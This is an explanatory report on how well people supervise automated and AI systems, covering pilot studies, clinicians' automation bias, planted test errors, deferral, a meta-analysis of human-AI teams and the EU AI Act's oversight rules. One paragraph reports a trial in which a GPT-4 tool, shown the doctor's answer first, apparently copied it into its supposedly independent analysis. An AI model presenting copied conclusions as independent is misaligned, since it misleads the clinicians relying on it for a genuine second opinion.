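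The 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Without the autopilot or the computer's steering guidance, they were a little rusty but mostly flew well, although only two said they ever practised this way. They had more trouble navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer and its map. Only one pilot completed this part without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude.

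Nearly all the pilots could still operate the beacon receiver, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science.

The researchers also made instruments fail after switching off the system that warns of such failures. When the altimeter was wrong, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it until they were over 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who did not check another altimeter. When the airspeed readings were false, as on Air France 447, all but one pilot followed them until the stall warning sounded. Most then correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust, and half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

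The study did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so it cannot prove that automation caused these weaknesses. The pilots also had a co-pilot who gave no advice, unlike on a real flight. Still, the contrast between good handling and poor navigation matches the 1971 results. Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA (2025) also feared that people would lose knowledge and abilities if AI took over their tasks.

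### Wandering attention

The same 16 pilots also flew as the monitoring pilot, who has to call out when the aircraft approaches an assigned altitude. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) reports that they missed 35 of 142 calls (25%) and that only one pilot made every call. When pilots were talking or operating equipment as a call came due, they made 42% of the calls, compared with 82% when they were only monitoring.

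About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and 36% of the time it was something unrelated to the flight. The monitoring role itself seemed to make this more likely. Although both pilots mainly watched the aircraft fly itself at the highest level of automation, they reported unrelated thoughts 41% of the time when monitoring and 21% when responsible for the controls.

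Pilots sometimes used their free time productively. In *Thoughts in flight*, an earlier simulator study of 18 pilots, Casner and Schooler (2014) found that pilots using more automation spent more of their time thinking ahead about the flight (56% of answers, compared with 29% with less automation). Their minds wandered more when the flight was going well (21%) than when they were missing a target altitude or speed (7%). This pattern is reasonable if pilots know when things are going badly, but a supervisor who has missed an error will think that all is well.

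Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that people cannot sustain perfect attention. UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?*, a news report on the altitude-call study, concludes that people are unlikely to get better at watching computers, however carefully employers select or train them. Casner and Schooler are less pessimistic. During approaches, pilots did 84% of their mind wandering in the natural breaks between altitude calls, where it did little harm. The researchers suggest that pilots might learn to do this deliberately and that reminders could help them return to an interrupted task, though they tested neither idea.

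Employers can also protect reviewers from interruptions while they are checking. The reviewer in the London diabetes case had started correcting the false summary when something distracted them.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

A supervisor who reaches her own answer before seeing the software's can compare the two, and the software can't influence her search for evidence. But this takes more time, and she may become attached to her answer. The Kenyan clinical officers wrote down their own assessments before seeing the AI's comments, and they rejected many objections that experts thought sound.

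Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared doctors' scores when the AI answered before them and when it answered after them. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs and pointed out disagreements. Doctors averaged 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

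This result does not rule out a benefit from judging first. The AI scored about 90% on its own, so doctors usually gained by following it, and the researchers did not plant errors to see whether judging first protected doctors from bad advice.

They did find a flaw in the software. When the doctor answered first, the AI received that answer before producing its supposedly independent analysis, and apparently copied from it. In a sample of these cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. To give an independent second opinion, the software should complete its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

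Clinics and screening programmes already use versions of this method. But neither the Kenyan trial nor MASAI compared the two orders, so only experiments have tested the order itself.

### Prompts for a second look

Software can also make people stop and think before they accept its answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this in an online experiment where 199 people chose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

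People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw only a suggestion and an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than those who don't, so they may help least the people most likely to accept answers unchecked. The participants were not professionals, and their choices did not affect anyone's health.

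To be effective, a prompt probably has to require some action or vary from one case to the next, like the traffic lights in the 2026 trial with physicians. Putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction did not reduce the number of problems that Skitka's students missed.

In the German breast screening programme, when a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again. These alerts led to about 200 cancer diagnoses among some 260,000 women screened with AI. They can catch a radiologist's mistake, but they don't help when the AI has missed the cancer too. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so this was not a controlled test of the alerts.

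### Why explanations often fail to help

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that clinicians did not catch significantly more of an AI's errors when it explained its advice. The 457 American clinicians diagnosed written cases that included chest X-rays, and sometimes saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy from a baseline of 73% by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them.

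When an explanation shows where the software found its evidence, the doctor still has to judge whether that evidence supports the diagnosis. A language model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, a busy supervisor may just treat its presence as a sign that the software is competent.

Explanations are more useful when they make checking quicker. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a hard maze much easier to check. In the London case, the software could have linked each diagnosis to a sentence in the hospital's letter. The reviewer would then have seen at once that no sentence mentioned diabetes.

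### Planted test items

Airport security software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then shows the screener whether she spotted them. She therefore sees weapons more often and gets feedback that she would otherwise almost never get. A hospital or content moderation platform could similarly plant errors in software output, provided it removed them before anyone acted on them.

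Planted errors also measure performance. Suppose a supervisor checks 1,000 outputs a day, and only one contains a real error. Planting 19 more would raise the share of outputs with errors to about 2%, while adding only about 2% to her workload. After 20 working days, her employer could use the 380 planted errors to estimate the share she catches, to within about four percentage points if it is near 80%.

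The main drawback of planting errors is that it leads to more false challenges. The supervisor in the signal detection example considers a miss 36 times as bad as a false challenge. If she adjusts her threshold to the error rate she sees, then with one error in 1,000 outputs she would catch 46% of errors and wrongly challenge about five outputs a day. With the planted errors, she would catch 87% but wrongly challenge about 85 a day. That is roughly 200 extra false challenges for each additional real error she catches, which is more than the 36 she would accept. Fewer planted errors might be enough to measure her performance without changing her threshold so much.

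Bainbridge worried that artificial failures would make operators distrust the system. Telling them immediately that an error was a test should reduce this problem. Unrealistic test errors are a harder problem, because supervisors may learn to spot them and still miss the software's own errors.

Airports have planted images in screeners' daily work for many years, but real bombs are so rare that it is hard to tell whether screeners catch more of them as a result. The best evidence that the method changes detection still comes from experiments like Wolfe's, in which targets were common for short bursts.

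### Practice without automation

The Polish study suggests that regular practice alone may not be enough to preserve a skill. The doctors did about 47% of the colonoscopies in the second period without AI, so they had plenty of unassisted practice. If AI did cause the fall in detection, they may also have needed feedback on the growths they missed. If the software helps patients, practising without it also means that some of them go without that help.

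Which automation pilots switch off when they fly by hand matters. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who hand-flew after an abandoned landing, but kept the computer's steering guidance and automatic thrust, missed 12 of 32 speed targets. Without both aids, they missed only two. The researchers think hand-flying with the guidance on probably isn't enough to keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp. They also recommend more practice in navigation and in diagnosing failures, possibly on computer-based simulators, which would be cheaper than a full cockpit.

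Full simulators let pilots practise failures too dangerous to attempt in flight, as in upset-recovery training. However, pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better in Casner's failure tests than other pilots. Their practice may have covered only a few familiar failures, a weakness BEA also found in airlines' exercises. Varying the scenarios adds to the cost of simulator time. Airlines routinely use simulator training, but crashes are so rare that most evidence of its effect must come from other simulator sessions.

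Hospitals and platforms could build similar exercises from their own software's past errors. That would also teach supervisors how the particular system fails.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

Software can handle the cases where its confidence is high and defer the rest to a person. Supervisors then have more time for each case, and a larger share of the cases they see contain errors. Suppose software produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and defers the 1,000 with the lowest confidence. If these include 60 of the errors, the supervisor reviews a tenth as many outputs, and 6% of them are wrong instead of 1%. But she cannot catch the other 40 errors, because they are in high-confidence outputs that she never sees.

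*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses past cases to work out when the AI's score is more reliable than a doctor's opinion. On British breast screening records, the method would have produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading without missing more cancers. Because this was calculated from old records, it does not show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the cases the method passed to them.

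Platforms already defer posts with middling scores to reviewers. In the MASAI trial, two radiologists read the riskiest mammograms and one read each of the others. The trial supports this cautious form of deferral, but it changed several things at once and never left a mammogram to the software alone.

If a company lets software decide high-confidence cases by itself, auditing a random sample of them would also give reviewers the practice with ordinary cases that they need to recognise unusual ones.

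## Whether a human supervisor improves decisions, and what the law requires

The pooled evidence mostly contradicts the idea that a person and an automated system together make better decisions than the system alone, at least for average accuracy. Employers rely on this idea when they train supervisors, and it is also the basis for laws that require human oversight. The EU's AI Act will soon apply such a requirement to a wide range of systems.

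### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The researchers compared the teams with people working alone, and also with whichever of the two was better alone. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

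g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

A g of 0.5 therefore means that the team did half a standard deviation better.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
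| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People working with AI did much better than people working alone, but slightly worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI. The improvement over people alone may be overstated, because the researchers found signs that journals had published successful experiments more readily. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better performer. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

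### Why it matters who is better

A supervisor can improve on the software only by recognising which of them is right when they disagree. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at recognising this. They cite experiments in which people used an AI that was right 73% of the time to identify fake hotel reviews and to classify pictures of birds. People working alone judged 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds correctly. With the AI, they judged 69% of the reviews correctly, which is worse than the AI alone, and 90% of the birds, which is better than either people or the AI alone.

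A rough calculation suggests that people handled disagreements with the AI better when judging birds than when judging reviews. The calculation assumes that people and the AI made mistakes independently, and that the team was right whenever both would have been right on their own and wrong whenever both would have been wrong. Under these assumptions, the observed scores imply that people chose the correct side in about 60% of disagreements over reviews, compared with 69% if they had always followed the AI. For the birds, they chose correctly in about 86% of disagreements, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

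This supports Bainbridge's worry about asking people to check software that outperforms them. But an organisation that cannot, for legal or ethical reasons, let software decide alone should compare the human-AI team with a person working alone, and the team usually did better.

The difference between tasks is less certain, since only 34 of the 370 effect sizes concerned creating content. Vaccaro and her co-authors think such tasks are more natural to split between a person and an AI, because the person can supply the knowledge or the idea while the AI fills in routine text. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but far too uncertain to show that dividing the task this way works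 better.

Most supervision resembles the decision tasks. A medical director approves or rejects a refusal, and a content reviewer removes a post or leaves it up. Editing a draft message is closer to creating content, but the doctors who edited AI replies to patients missed most of the planted errors.

### Whether feedback would help

The participants in these experiments may have had too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined all 74 papers that Vaccaro's team had used (*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2025). In a typical experiment, people made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice or feedback on whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

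When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, teams tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30, −0.18 to 0.48). This is plausible, because people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations accompany wrong answers. But no experiment varied only the feedback, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible.

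Supervisors at work often get no feedback, or get it years later, as when a cancer registry reveals a missed tumour. In the experiments by Vinas and her colleagues, physicians believed a false label despite feedback. Employers would probably have to choose informative cases and show supervisors how each one turned out.

### Clinicians using AI

*AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a Hindustan Times column by the physician Rajiva Gupta, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. But fewer than half of the teams in that analysis did better than both the clinician and the AI working separately.

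The seven-point gain doesn't show that the clinicians caught the AI's errors. Suppose a clinician is right in 75% of cases and her AI in 85%. If she copies every answer, she gains ten points without catching any of the AI's errors. If she gains only seven, her own decisions have made her three points less accurate than the AI alone. Researchers have to report the AI's score as well as hers to show whether she is supervising effectively.

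Doctors may fare worse in that comparison when the AI is a language model. Gupta also cites a 2026 study of 311 simulated cases in which an AI system diagnosed 87.8% correctly and physicians 78.1%. If that gap held in practice, Vaccaro's results suggest that giving a physician the final say might well make diagnoses less accurate. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26–36%. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

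Another difficulty is that studies define effectiveness inconsistently, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies by Strong, Rogers and colleagues. Most of those studies were about interpreting diagnostic evidence. Fewer covered administrative work, where the London summary error occurred.

People and AI can nevertheless work well together. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of written cases in which groups of several people and several AI systems made the most reliable diagnoses, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes. But a collective gives some weight to the answers of several doctors and systems, whereas a lone supervisor can override a correct answer or accept a wrong one. The study therefore supports combining independent opinions more than it supports having one person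 approve the AI's.

### Rare, severe errors

Most of these experiments measured average accuracy, but people often defend human supervision as protection against rare disasters. Vaccaro and her co-authors write that keeping a person involved may be worthwhile even where AI is more accurate on average, if that person reduces the number of rare but very serious errors.

An invented example shows how a supervisor can lower accuracy and still reduce total harm. Software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong, 195 with minor consequences and five with severe ones. A supervisor corrects 60 of the minor errors and three of the severe ones, but she also overturns 150 correct decisions, each of which becomes a minor error. The number of errors rises from 200 to 287, so accuracy falls from 98.0% to 97.1%. If a severe error is 1,000 times as bad as a minor one, she reduces total harm by more than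 half. If it is ten times as bad, she increases total harm by about a quarter, and if it is 30 times as bad, total harm is unchanged.

An ordinary experiment would be unlikely to detect that benefit. At this rate, 100 people making 30 decisions each would encounter only one or two severe errors in total. Researchers can plant more errors, as several did with doctors, but the prevalence effect may make the result too optimistic.

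The pooled studies therefore don't refute the argument from rare disasters. But that argument needs its own evidence, because a supervisor is not more likely to notice an error just because it is severe.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its rules on human oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Rules for particular fields include Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act on moderation complaints, American state laws on insurance denials, and EASA's proposed specifications for aviation.

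Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must enable the supervisor, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
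- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

The requirement of a safe state is important because a stop button protects people only if someone has worked out what happens after the system stops. When the autopilot on flight 447 switched itself off, it left the pilots with a harder task than the one it had been doing.

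Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must itself choose supervisors with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. A company that let its reviewers spend 1.2 seconds on each decision would struggle to show that it had met this duty. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

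The AI Act's duty on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because it requires only that supervisors can stay aware of the bias. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail, and many still followed its wrong instructions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans each radiologist reads. The paper also argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A regulator cannot inspect a radiologist's awareness, though it could ask what share of planted errors she caught.

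These duties are not yet in force. The original deadline for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For AI built into products covered by certain EU product-safety laws, it is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

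### Green's critique

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world, including the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised that a person must have discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

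Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask. An organisation can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone nominally review them. Giving people real discretion often doesn't help. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges regularly overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, typically in harmful ways, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Policies that call for meaningful oversight don't define it and rely on measures such as explanations, which often fail to help people find errors.

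His second objection is that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it can change sentences, so it has to be accurate and fair enough for that purpose. By relying on the judge's discretion, the court avoided deciding whether COMPAS met that standard.

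Green wants a public agency to show in writing, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision. Green argues that the algorithm's role should be smaller the more a decision depends on individual circumstances, and that some uses should be banned however accurate the algorithm is. If the agency plans to combine the algorithm with human judgement, it would also have to show beforehand that people can supervise it and that decisions improve. Green suggests testing this first on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who will do the work. The public or an elected body would decide from the evidence whether to approve the system, and the agency would keep monitoring it afterwards.

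### Replies to Green

Human oversight can work in particular settings. In Vaccaro's analysis, human-AI teams outperformed both people alone and AI alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers without recalling more healthy women. These results could support an argument that the evidence is less bleak than Green suggests, but they are compatible with requiring an institution to prove that oversight works in its own setting. The Swedish trial is an unusually thorough example of the evidence Green wants.

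Better design could also make supervisors more effective. Green accepts this and recommends more research on methods such as having people decide before they see the algorithm's answer. He doubts that design can solve the whole problem, partly for the reasons Bainbridge gave. He also argues that even perfect supervision would not justify an unjust use of an algorithm, and would make that use harder to criticise.

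In practice, an agency also can't easily prove that supervisors will catch rare, severe errors. It could plant 100 severe errors in a test and measure the share that supervisors catch to within about ten percentage points, but the result would probably overstate the share they catch in real work. The test is still useful, because if supervisors miss most severe errors even when these are common, the agency should not rely on them to catch rare ones.

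If software makes better decisions than people do, delaying its use until an agency has tested it also harms those who would have benefited. Green partly allows for this, since he would let a trustworthy algorithm make most decisions that need little discretion. He would leave other decisions to people by default until the evidence supports using the algorithm. That default is reasonable where mistakes can deprive someone of liberty or benefits, but the case for it is weaker where people working alone already make many serious errors.

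Article 14 could accommodate much of Green's proposal, because it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". Regulators could interpret that word as requiring tests of how real supervisors handle the system's errors. If they instead accept a training certificate and a stop button, Green's second objection will also apply to the AI Act.

### Who takes the blame

Rules on oversight also affect who gets the blame when something goes wrong. Green draws on the work of Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who argued in 2019 that the nearest human operator tends to take the blame when a system they barely control fails. She called this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that deforms to protect the people inside. The operator instead protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

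Green's example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the police for relying on the match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined the detective and his commander. Yet the chief also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated further, but he had not chosen to use such an unreliable system in a city with a large Black population. Facial recognition was known to be less accurate for Black faces.

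The NHS spokesman called the false diabetes diagnosis in London a one-off human error, which also fits Elish's argument. But organisations do not always escape blame. The French appeal court held Airbus and Air France responsible for the crash of flight 447, and the NTSB did not put the main blame for the Washington collision on the controller.

Removing all responsibility from supervisors could lead to more errors. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. A fair rule might hold supervisors responsible for checks that they had the time, information and authority to make, and hold the organisation responsible for the rest.

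The public does not necessarily blame the nearest person either. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that participants held the hospital more responsible for unintended injuries from medical care when AI was involved than when a physician had acted alone. Participants also said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action. These reactions were weaker when the physician had worked interactively with the AI.

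The participants' answers may not predict what injured patients would do, and less blame for the hospital does not necessarily mean more for the physician. But the result gives hospitals a reason to involve a physician whether or not she makes care safer. If patients cannot tell a careful review from a nominal one, a hospital could reduce the blame it faces by having a physician sign off without enough time to check the AI's work.
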